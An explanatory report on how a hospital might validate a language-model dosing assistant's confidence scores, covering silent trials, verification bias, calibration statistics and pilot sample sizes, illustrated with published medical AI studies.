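### Can a score detect consistent errors?

Many confidence scores depend on how consistent a model's answers are, and Chen, Da and colleagues argue that this is a basic mistake. For example, if the invented assistant repeats an outdated maximum dose in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is the same as if it had repeated the right dose equally consistently.

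The argument fits semantic entropy well. Chen, Da and colleagues also apply it to a model's stated probability that its answer is true, where it fits less well. They describe this probability as a measure of distance from clusters inside the model, and their evidence is a plot of one model's internal states. But a model might in principle draw on real knowledge when it reviews its own answer. They do not apply the argument to token probabilities, agreement between separately trained models, or classifiers trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect.

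A short calculation shows how much consistent errors can hurt. Let $f$ be the share of errors that the model repeats so steadily that their scores look just like those of correct answers. Against these errors, a correct answer wins half the comparisons. Even if the score ranks every other error perfectly,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le(1-f)\cdot 1+f\cdot\tfrac12=1-\frac{f}{2}.$$

If a score can't distinguish 40% of errors from correct answers, its AUROC can't exceed 0.80. An AUROC of 0.90 is still possible when the score can't distinguish a fifth of all errors. Chen, Da and colleagues are therefore right that a good average can hide the most dangerous cases.

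They answer several objections. One is that uncertainty should measure what a model believes, and that false beliefs are a separate problem. They reply that a safeguard is useless in practice if it reports high confidence in a false answer, which is surely correct for a hospital. To the objection that larger models will solve the problem, they reply that training on human preferences can make models sound authoritative whether or not their answers are right.

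The best reply to their argument is that a signal doesn't have to contain the truth to predict it. Cronbach and Meehl make this point with the thermometer. People came to trust a column of mercury as a measure of heat, though it doesn't look like one, because its expansion matched what they could feel and then proved more regular than touch. Researchers can come to trust agreement between samples in the same way, if they test it against correct labels and find out where it fails.

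Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard provide evidence for this reply in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026). They trained simple classifiers to combine several confidence signals, using answers they had labelled as correct or incorrect. Across four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the best combination beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, and gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. Combinations of signals from sampled answers, without token probabilities, did nearly as well as combinations of all the signals.

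On coding problems, where tests determined whether a program was correct, the best combinations of signals reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89. Agreement between samples must therefore contain information about correctness, at least for code. But these combinations improved on the best single signal by only 0.01 to 0.02. A classifier can learn from labels how much weight to give each signal, but labels can't help it detect an error that doesn't affect any of the signals.

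Which signals help detect an error depends on why the model is wrong. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) finds that no family of detectors is best on every benchmark. It argues that uncertainty signals suit cases where the model lacks the relevant knowledge or its reasoning is unstable, because its answers then tend to vary. Checking answers against a source works well when a reliable one is available, and is the natural way to catch an outdated dose that the model repeats every time.

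Chen, Da and colleagues recommend judging a score by the share of errors it catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This test would suit the invented hospital poorly. The pilot has 800 correct answers, and 0.1% of 800 is less than one answer, so the pilot could not measure a rate that low. The hospital is also willing to check 230 of the 800 correct answers (29%) to catch 170 errors.

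The hospital would learn more by asking the assistant, ten more times each, the 30 questions it got wrong with a score of 0.90 or higher. If it gives the same wrong dose every time for most of them, sampling more answers or adjusting the threshold slightly will not help much, and the hospital should add a check against the formulary. If the doses vary, a score based on agreement between samples might catch errors that the present score misses, and the hospital would then need to test that score on new cases.

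## How should the pilot be run before anyone relies on the score?

The invented hospital can collect new cases in two ways. In a retrospective test, it takes questions from its records, runs the assistant on them and compares the scores with the pharmacists' verdicts. In a silent trial, it scores the assistant's answers to live questions but keeps the scores in a file that the prescribers and pharmacists making decisions can't open. Both groups carry on as before, with a full check of every answer.

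The retrospective test should come first because it takes fewer resources. The hospital can run a thousand stored questions overnight, add rare ones on purpose, and compare several scores on the same answers. If a score can't separate correct from incorrect answers even in this test, a silent trial would be a waste of time. But a good result may depend on features of the stored data that differ in live use.

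*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model, tested at a children's hospital in Toronto, that predicted from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in a silent trial, where it labelled every kidney as obstructed. The patients in the trial were younger, and the affected kidney was more often on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the stored images were JPEG files and the live ones were PNG files. Saving the live images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84.

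The threshold still gave different results after this repair. The researchers had set it to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. It correctly cleared 69% of the unobstructed ones on stored images, but only 26% on the repaired live images. The invented hospital could have a similar problem if its AUROC held up on the wards but far fewer answers scored above 0.90. Kwong and colleagues had used the first silent trial to fix the model, so that trial could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model with the new data and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients, in which the model's AUROC was 0.92.

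| Question about the score | Test on stored cases | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Does it separate correct from incorrect answers? | Yes, for the stored cases | Yes, for the cases that arrive during the trial |
| Where should the threshold be? | Good for choosing one | Good for testing one |
| Does every question get a score in time? | Rarely shows this | Shows this |
| How many full checks would it save? | Only if the stored cases have the same mix as live ones | Shows this |
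| Do people decide better when they see it? | Cannot show this | Cannot show this |

Answering the last question requires a trial in which people see the score. A silent trial also collects rare cases slowly, so the hospital may still need to test the score on stored ones.

### What a test on stored cases leaves open

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively compared several confidence scores on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Four models each answered every case 20 times. One of the scores, the Top Weighted Score, multiplies the share of answers choosing each option by the mean confidence stated for that option, and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 answers choose option A with a mean confidence of 80%, option A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48.

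| Model | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, share giving the commonest answer | AUROC, Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The combined score did best for three of the four models, but the sample is too small for firm conclusions. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% interval around 0.826 is 0.731 to 0.920, which includes the 0.790 for simple agreement. Han and colleagues also devised the combined score on these same 94 cases and warn that it may fit them too closely.

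The combined score also had the lowest ECE for three models. However, the product of two fractions is no higher than either of them, so the combined score will tend to lower the ECE of an overconfident model even if the score is no better at identifying wrong answers.

Before live use, a hospital would still need to test the score on questions prescribers ask in their own words, without five answer options. The researchers started with 330 quizzes and dropped the 236 that were not multiple choice. The hospital would also need to set a threshold in advance and try it on new cases, which nobody has done. Twenty answers to one case took GPT-5 almost 30 minutes on average and Gemini 3 Pro about 18. Han and colleagues think ten answers would be enough, which would still take roughly 16 and 9 minutes. Running the requests in parallel would shorten the wait, but the hospital would have to test whether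 the score reliably arrives before the prescriber needs the dose.

### A silent trial in detail

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a plan that, like the invented hospital's, uses a score to decide when staff can skip a check. Patients with lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, need a test for mutations in the EGFR gene, which determine the best first treatment. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, so Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York also runs a rapid test. The rapid test takes about two days, but it misses some mutations and uses up tissue that sequencing may need.

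The researchers' model, EAGLE, estimates the probability of a mutation from a scanned image of the biopsy. Under their plan, the laboratory would skip the rapid test only if this probability was very low or very high. Sequencing would still follow.

On stored slides, EAGLE had an AUROC of 0.90 for samples from the original tumour but only 0.75 for samples from where the cancer had spread, so the team limited the plan to original tumours. The team then used a separate set of stored slides to choose three pairs of thresholds, from strict to loose, that kept the combined procedure about as accurate as the rapid test alone. From May to August 2024, the team ran EAGLE on 197 live samples without changing the thresholds and compared the results with sequencing.

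| EAGLE, original tumours | Stored slides used to set thresholds | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.890 |
| Rapid tests avoided, strictest thresholds | 25% | 18% |
| Rapid tests avoided, loosest thresholds | 43% | 43% |
| Negative results that were right, loosest thresholds | 95.2% | 96.3% |

The AUROC hardly changed, but the strictest thresholds avoided fewer tests than expected, possibly by chance. Campanella and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the new procedure is no worse than the rapid test. With the loosest thresholds, the new procedure's figure was 96.3% (interval 93.0% to 99.2%), compared with 95.4% for the rapid test, so the trial can't rule out that the new procedure is slightly less accurate.

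A great strength of the design, though, is that sequencing provided a reference result whatever EAGLE's score was, so the researchers didn't have to choose which results to check. EAGLE's results were ready after a median of 44 minutes. The trial could not show whether patients would get better treatment, and the researchers call for a further trial to find out.

Much of the work in such a trial is keeping track of cases. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for pathology, and three institutions have used it to run EAGLE silently. STEP searches the laboratory's records on a schedule, submits each eligible slide once, and attaches later information such as a sequencing result. If a job crashes, STEP can record a failed result so the case stays in the data. The paper gives no accuracy results from the three sites, so it is evidence that the software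 can run in different laboratories, but not that EAGLE works equally well in all of them.

### A protocol for the pilot

The invented hospital could run its own silent trial in seven steps.

1. State the intended use and the decision. For example, pharmacists will use answers about inpatient doses without a full check if the assistant's confidence is 0.90 or higher. The hospital should also list the kinds of question it excludes, as Campanella's team did with samples from cancers that had spread, and write down the highest error rate it would accept above the threshold.

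2. Freeze the model, prompt and scoring method. The hospital should record the dated model version, all the text that the software puts before the answer, the sampling settings, and the rule that turns the output into a score. A supplier may update a hosted model without notice, so the hospital should ask for a fixed version and rerun a few standard questions each week to detect changes. It can't freeze the formulary, because patients need current doses, but it can log which version the assistant used for each answer.

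3. Set the threshold on separate data. The hospital can use stored questions or an earlier period of live ones. If it chose 0.90 this way, it should apply 0.90 to the trial's 1,000 answers even if 0.92 later looks better. A new threshold would need new cases.

4. Sample live cases. The simplest method is to take every eligible question over several whole weeks, including nights and weekends. If there are too many, a computer should pick a random sample, because staff might choose the interesting ones. The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do with follow-up questions and repeats, since the same question asked twice in an hour adds little new evidence. The number of cases needs its own calculation.

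5. Record every output, including refusals and failures. Suppose the invented hospital needed 1,050 questions to get its 1,000 scored answers, because the assistant refused 30 and timed out on 20. The 600 answers above the threshold would then be 57% of the questions, not 60%. The missing answers may also be unusual. If the assistant tends to time out on patients with long records, the remaining questions will be easier than those on the wards.

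6. Obtain blinded reference judgements. The expert panel rates the answers without seeing their scores, using only the patient information that was available when the prescriber asked. Routine checks continue, but a single pharmacist's quick check can't replace the panel's verdict. If the panel finds a dangerous error that the routine check missed, it must tell the ward immediately, which it can do without learning the score.

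7. Run the analysis fixed in advance. Before the first live case, the hospital should write the analysis code and try it on stored answers. The plan should name the main result, which here is the error rate at or above 0.90 with its margin of error, and say how to count refusals and questions with no single right answer. Checking the results every week and stopping when they look good would make the score seem better than it is.

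Updating a system during a pilot is a sensible way to improve it, but only cases after the last update can test the version that people will use. *AI is already in the theatre of war* describes the silent testing of PEACH, a chatbot that answers questions about a hospital's protocols for surgical patients. Across 240 real cases, clinicians made their decisions first and then compared the chatbot's output with guidelines and expert consensus. The developers checked its errors for potential harm and updated it when they found deficiencies.

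The same steps would work outside medicine. A law firm could have its lawyers check every answer from a research tool as usual while the software logs confidence scores that the lawyers can't see. A separate panel could then judge the answers.

### Why high-scoring answers need random checks

Reference judgements take a lot of time. Rating each of the invented hospital's 1,000 answers twice would take 100 hours, before any adjudication. The hospital might therefore concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the panel rates all 400 answers that score below the 0.90 threshold but only a random 60 of the 600 above it, which takes 46 hours. The panel finds 170 errors below the threshold and 3 above it. The score then appears to flag 98% of errors, because 170 of the 173 errors found are below the threshold.

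The true figure is 85%. The 60 answers represent 600, so the 3 errors represent 30, and the score flags 170 of the 200 errors. This distortion, called verification bias, occurs when an answer's chance of being checked depends on its score.

The correction is to divide each checked answer by its chance of selection, a method known as inverse probability weighting. Let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and let $\pi_i$ be its chance of selection. If $F$ is the set of checked answers below the threshold and $C$ is the set of all checked answers, then

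$$\text{share of errors flagged}=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}e_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in C}e_i/\pi_i}=\frac{170/1}{170/1+3/0.1}=\frac{170}{200}.$$

Verification bias affects most of the other statistics too.

| Invented dosing assistant | 460 checked answers, unweighted | Each of the 60 counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that score below 0.90 | 98% | 85% |
| Correct answers that score 0.90 or higher | 20% | 71% |
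| Overall accuracy | 62% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0.110 | 0.056 |
| Error rate at or above 0.90 | 5% | 5% |

Without weighting, the score looks better than it is at flagging errors and much worse at recognising correct answers. The hospital's plan depends on the error rate above the threshold, which needs no correction because the panel chose the 60 answers at random from that group.

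Medical tests often have the same problem. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, describe an example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detects 91% of cancers. The estimate falls to 57% after correcting for the people who did not have one.

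The correction assumes that the unchecked answers resemble the checked ones with similar scores. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) recommends planning for missing data before a study begins, for example by checking a random sample of people with normal results. If the invented hospital's pharmacists instead picked 60 answers that looked odd and found 12 errors, the same weighting would give an estimate of 120 errors above the threshold, and the estimated share of errors flagged would fall to 59%. If they picked 60 easy answers and found no errors, it would rise to 100%.

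Naaktgeboren and colleagues also describe testing how much the result depends on this assumption by calculating it with every unchecked case counted first one way and then the other. The score would flag 98% of errors if all 540 unchecked answers were correct, and 24% if all were wrong. Only the random selection gives the hospital good reason to choose a figure in between.

If nobody checked answers that scored above the threshold, every known error would be below it, and the score would appear to flag 100% of errors. Even a random score would appear to do this. Lenders face a similar problem, because they see repayment only from the applicants they approve. If the hospital started using its threshold and stopped checking high-scoring answers, it would lose the evidence it needs to find out that the threshold was wrong.

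Random checks still leave a lot of uncertainty when they find only a few errors.

| Errors found in the 60 invented answers | Estimated errors in all 600 | Estimated share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 94% |
| 2 | 20 | 89% |
| 3 | 30 | 85% |
| 4 | 40 | 81% |
| 5 | 50 | 77% |

Finding 3 errors in 60 gave exactly the right answer by luck. The 95% interval around that 5% error rate runs from about 1% to 14%, so the score might flag anywhere from 67% to 96% of errors. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a human papillomavirus test reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because the researchers found no missed cases among the women they checked. A single missed case would have cut the rate to 70%.

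Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the true AUROC was 0.75 and only 10% of people had their results verified, mostly those with high test values. In five repeats, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. The average over 2,000 repeats was close to the true value, but the correction could be badly wrong in any one study. The invented hospital would do better to move some of its panel's time from the 400 low-scoring answers to the 600 high-scoring ones.

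Hospitals that rely on voluntary feedback have less information for judging a tool's accuracy. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* discusses a tool that suggested which surgical patients needed extra medical care. Physicians gave feedback on only 1,077 of 6,193 cases. The tool's reported sensitivity of 0.94 comes from those cases alone, and the physicians may have known what the tool had recommended. The cases were not a random sample, so no simple set of weights would correct the figure.

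### What published silent trials have tested

Many silent trials do little checking of this kind. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) identified 891 articles published since 2015 and included 75. Nearly all reported technical metrics such as AUROC. Far fewer reported checking outputs against the clinical truth at the site where the system ran, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked.

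A chest X-ray trial in Greater Manchester tested an AI system live without such checks. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran the system silently on 13,802 X-rays to see which findings should move a patient up the queue. They assumed that 1% of these patients had cancer, without finding out which ones did, and took the system's sensitivity of 95.87% from 1,282 earlier patients whose cancers radiologists had been able to see on an X-ray.

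Bramley and colleagues estimate that 99.95% of the patients the system didn't prioritise were free of lung cancer visible on X-ray. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If 1% of patients have cancer, choosing patients at random would give 99%, and a system with only 70% sensitivity on live X-rays would still give about 99.6%. The trial gives a good estimate of the extra workload, since the system would have prioritised about 22% of X-rays, but its evidence on missed cancers comes almost entirely from the earlier patients. Some of the authors work for the companies that supplied the AI system and the platform it ran on.

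There is no agreed standard that would have required more. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, published by Adelaide University in February 2026, says there were still no formal guidelines for silent trials. Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is trying to provide them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* as an international group that wants silent trials to cover more than accuracy, including fairness to local patient groups, data security, and how a tool fits into people's work. McCradden, who leads the project, would like hospitals to be required to run silent trials before they adopt AI tools.

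McCradden and colleagues also suggest using silent trials to select thresholds. This fits the protocol above if the hospital chooses the threshold in one period and tests it in a later one.

A PubMed search found no silent trial that tested a language model's confidence or hallucination score itself, though one may exist elsewhere. In the closest study, *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether users of an assistant built into an academic medical center's patient records would reject an answer with a thumbs-down. The model had an AUROC of 0.719 on 19 weeks of later feedback.

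Their model makes its prediction before the assistant writes anything, so it can identify risky questions but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The users' verdicts, like other satisfaction ratings, are a poor substitute for correctness. The researchers also retrained the model every week, so the result applies more to their method for producing scores than to any one fixed score.

The feedback was also far from a random sample. Users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Nurses gave feedback much more often than resident doctors, who used the assistant often but rarely rated it. In the test period, users rejected about 39% of the answers they rated, but their opinion of the unrated answers is unknown.

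## How many cases does the pilot need?

A pilot needs far fewer answers to estimate how often an assistant is right than to test whether its confidence scores are accurate. If the invented hospital's pharmacists judge 100 random answers and find 80 correct, the 95% interval for overall accuracy is 71% to 87%. That is wide, but it rules out an assistant that is wrong half the time. Testing calibration requires splitting the same 100 answers by confidence, and ten equal groups would have only ten answers each. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, a group with a confidence of 0.90 should average one error, but it would contain none 35% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

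Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how misleading a small sample can be. They took a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, and simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each. In the simulation, the model's predictions were perfectly calibrated. Yet among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed rate of deterioration ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the studies. A hospital that ran one of these studies could easily have rejected a perfectly calibrated model.

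### The calibration slope

Riley and colleagues calculate a sample size for each statistic that matters and use the largest. In their example, the most demanding statistic is the calibration slope, which shows whether scores are too extreme or too close together. It uses log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and comes from fitting

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{correct})=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{logit}(p),$$

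where $p$ is the confidence and $\beta$ is the slope. The ideal slope is 1. As Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, explain, a slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, while a slope above 1 means that the predictions are not spread out enough. For example, if the slope were 0.5 and $\alpha$ were 0, answers with a score of 0.96 would be correct only 83% of the time.

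The invented assistant has only two scores, so its slope is the difference in log-odds between the two accuracies (95% and 57.5%) divided by the difference between the two scores (0.96 and 0.70):

$$\beta=\frac{2.94-0.30}{3.18-0.85}=1.13.$$

The slope is above 1 even though the assistant is overconfident, because the slope measures only the spread of the scores. The hospital also has to compare mean confidence (85.6%) with overall accuracy (80%).

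The standard error of this slope shows why calibration takes so much data:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\beta)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{570}+\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{230}+\frac{1}{170}}}{3.18-0.85}=0.091.$$

The four fractions come from the counts of correct and incorrect answers above the threshold, then below it. If any count is small, the slope is imprecise. Here the 30 errors above 0.90 account for nearly three-quarters of the variance, so collecting more low-scoring answers would do little to reduce it. The denominator also matters, because the same counts would give a less precise slope if the scores were closer together.

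The table compares the sample sizes from Riley and colleagues' example with approximate ones for the invented hospital. The margins are for 95% intervals.

| Target | Covid-19 model: patients | Invented assistant: answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, within about 5 percentage points | 423 | 250 |
| AUROC, within 0.05 | 347 | 340 |
| Calibration slope, within 0.15 | 949 | 1,420 |
| Calibration slope, within 0.10 | 2,137 | 3,200 |

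The 949 patients include 408 who deteriorated, and these are the events. For a confidence score, an event is an incorrect answer, and the predicted risk is 1 minus the confidence. This switch from correct to incorrect answers doesn't change the slope or AUROC. But the hospital can't copy the figure of 949, because 43% of the covid-19 patients deteriorated and only 20% of the assistant's answers are wrong.

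Narrowing the margin from 0.15 to 0.10 requires a sample about 2.25 times as large, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. Riley and colleagues doubt that the added precision justifies the larger sample. In their simulations, the observed rates varied by only about 0.05 to 0.15 over most of the range with 949 patients, and by 0.05 to 0.10 with 2,137.

An older rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) supported this rule in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by drawing repeated samples from the records of more than two million patients, and recommended 200 or more events where possible. As an example of too few events, they cite a published study that had only one and reported perfect discrimination, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

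The invented pilot has 200 errors, exactly enough to meet the higher standard, but only 30 are in answers scoring above the 0.90 threshold. Snell and colleagues found that even 200 events and 200 non-events can be too few to measure calibration precisely. Riley and colleagues advise that, at the very least, a study should be precise around the scores where people will make decisions. If pharmacists will see only "check" or "no check", the hospital should therefore base its sample size on the error rate above 0.90. Estimating a rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 high-scoring answers, or about 760 answers in all. The total would be smaller if the panel deliberately checked a larger share of the high-scoring answers.

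### Where language models may break the assumptions

These calculations require a guess at how the scores will be distributed, which Riley and colleagues call perhaps the most difficult input. They had a published histogram to work from, but a hospital with a new assistant usually has nothing similar, and changing the prompt can alter the distribution.

*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives simpler formulas that assume the log-odds follow a bell curve. This is plausible for a medical model that adds up many risk factors, and the formulas tolerate modest departures from it. The log-odds could be much further from a bell curve for a language model that mostly outputs 0.90 or 0.95. If it also outputs 1.00, which has infinite log-odds, the hospital has to replace that score with a number such as 0.99 or 0.999. The choice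 affects the slope, so the hospital should make it before seeing the results. Simulating from the assistant's actual scores is safer than using a formula.

For scores based on repeated answers, the pilot also needs enough answers per question. With five answers, the share that agree can only be a multiple of 20%, and another five might give a different share. Adding more questions would not make each question's score less noisy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, simulated using fewer answers per question and found that both ECE and AUROC got worse as the number fell. It concluded that 10 to 20 answers per question were enough.

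### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Small samples make most statistics less precise, and they also push ECE upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant gives ten answers a confidence of 0.90.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Chance | Gap between accuracy and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.10 |
| 9 | 39% | 0 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.10 |
| 7 | 6% | 0.20 |
| 6 or fewer | 1% | 0.30 or more |

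The average gap is 0.07, although the true gap is zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) traces this to the absolute value in the formula for ECE. Chance differences in either direction count as positive, so they can't cancel.

The same calculation works for a whole set of answers. If a perfectly calibrated score takes the ten values 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95 equally often, its ECE will average 0.104 with 100 answers, 0.033 with 1,000 and 0.010 with 10,000. A hospital that compared its own result from 100 answers with a vendor's from 10,000 might conclude that calibration was ten times worse on its wards, even though the score was perfectly calibrated in both samples. The Brier score, by contrast, is a simple average over answers, so a small sample makes it less precise but not systematically too high.

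The bias is largest for well-calibrated scores, according to simulations based on image classifiers in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020). It matters less when calibration is poor. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the ECE of the language model DeepSeek-8B on random subsets of a set of 771 questions. The average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500, while the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 is too low, because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 questions overlap heavily. For fresh samples of 500, the standard deviation would be about 0.013.

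One remedy is to subtract the part of the error that chance would produce. Kumar and colleagues do this for the squared version of calibration error:

$$\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_m(1-\mathrm{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

For the ten answers at 0.90, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.009, so the corrected value averages zero, though it can be slightly negative in a single sample. Ordinary ECE has no equally simple correction, so Kumar and colleagues estimate its bias by simulation.

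Roelofs and colleagues propose another remedy, ECE-sweep, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses for language models. ECE-sweep puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. This assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, but Omar's study found four models that were more confident when wrong. For such a model, ECE-sweep could stop at a single bin, and the model would look perfectly calibrated if its average confidence matched its overall accuracy.

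To see how large ECE gets by chance, the hospital can also simulate correct and incorrect answers, assuming that every score is exactly right. For the invented assistant's 1,000 answers, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.011, so the observed 0.056 is good evidence of miscalibration. With 100 answers, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.035 on average, and 0.056 or more roughly 15% of the time.

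### How many error-free answers rule out a rare error?

Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than 1% of answers above the threshold contain a severe error. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no severe errors in $n$ independent answers would be $0.99^n$. The hospital needs this to be 5% or less:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}=298.1$$

The pilot needs 299 consecutive answers without a severe error to exclude a severe-error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. When $n$ answers contain no severe errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on that rate at about $3/n$.

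*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean results. At six minutes of pharmacists' time per answer, checking that many would take about 300 hours, compared with 30 hours for 299 answers. Kaur also points out that a clean result is no evidence about questions unlike those in the test, however many questions the test included.

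The hospital has to choose the 299 answers in advance. If it kept checking answers until it found 299 in a row without an error, even an assistant with too many errors would eventually pass.

A good assistant can also fail the test, since one with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 error-free answers. A larger test can allow for an occasional error. Finding at most one error in 473 answers, or at most two in 628, also excludes a rate above 1%. These numbers apply to any kind of error the hospital counts, but the hospital still has to decide what rate it can tolerate.

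### Several questions about the same patient

The calculations so far treat every answer as independent. On a ward, prescribers may ask several questions about one patient, and if the assistant misreads the patient's kidney function, it may get all of them wrong. The usual correction is to multiply the required number of questions by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same patient.

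If 1,000 questions come from 200 patients, five each, and the correlation within patients is 0.1, the design effect is $1+4\times0.1=1.4$. The questions then give as much information about accuracy as $1{,}000/1.4$, or about 714, independent ones. If they came from 40 patients, 25 each, they would be worth only about 294. Recruiting more patients is therefore better than asking more questions about each one.

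Errors can cluster by drug as well as by patient. One wrong formulary entry could cause the same error for every patient who takes that drug. Repeated answers to one question are also related, so asking 200 questions five times each does not give 1,000 independent cases. Kaur gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the documentation reports problems with four prompts. It does not give the number of problematic responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

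The design effect is good enough for planning but not for every analysis. Kaur warns against putting 714 into an exact confidence interval as if it were a real count, and recommends methods that model the clustering directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group. These can fail when there are few questions. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that let accuracy vary between groups gave reliable intervals across sample sizes.

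### What a small pilot can still deliver

A pilot with 100 answers can give the hospital several useful estimates, but it can't validate the score. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for the invented assistant, assuming independent answers and the same underlying results at both sample sizes.

| Invented dosing assistant | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 71% to 87% | 77% to 82% |
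| Share scoring 0.90 or higher (60%) | 50% to 69% | 57% to 63% |
| Error rate at or above 0.90 (5%) | 1% to 14% | 3.5% to 7% |
| Kappa between two pharmacists (0.63) | 0.43 to 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| AUROC (0.78) | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Calibration slope (1.13) | 0.57 to 1.70 | 0.95 to 1.31 |

The smaller pilot gives a rough idea of the spread of scores, the overall error rate and whether the pharmacists need a clearer definition of an error, but almost no information about the slope. It could still reveal a serious failure. If 12 of the 60 answers above the threshold were wrong, the interval for the error rate would be 12% to 32%, and the hospital could reasonably stop. But a good result could be luck. If the true error rate were 5%, the pharmacists would still find at most one error among the 60 answers about 19% of the time, and the observed error rate would then be at most a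 third of the true rate.

*CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) sets out reporting guidelines for randomised pilot trials. It advises against formal tests of whether a treatment works, because pilots are usually too small, and recommends basing the number of participants on what researchers need to learn about feasibility. The guidelines do not cover studies of confidence scores, but the same reasoning applies to them. *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* adds that calling an underpowered study a pilot does not justify its small size.

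In *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, Sim (2019) explains how pilot results can also distort the next study. Researchers tend to go ahead only when the pilot looks good, so the pilots that lead to larger studies tend to have overestimated the benefit. If researchers use the inflated estimate to choose a sample size, the larger study will be too small. Sim recommends deciding what difference would be worth finding instead of taking it from the pilot. The invented hospital's protocol does this by fixing the highest acceptable error rate in advance.

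Stalp, Schneider and colleagues' *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* (2026) tested ten specialists, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on treatment decisions for abnormal cervical cells. The study assessed the models' answers and not their confidence, but it had the same problem of size. Because it was a pilot, the researchers did no power analysis to calculate how many cases they needed to detect a given difference. They used 23 cases, in diagnostic groups of three to seven.

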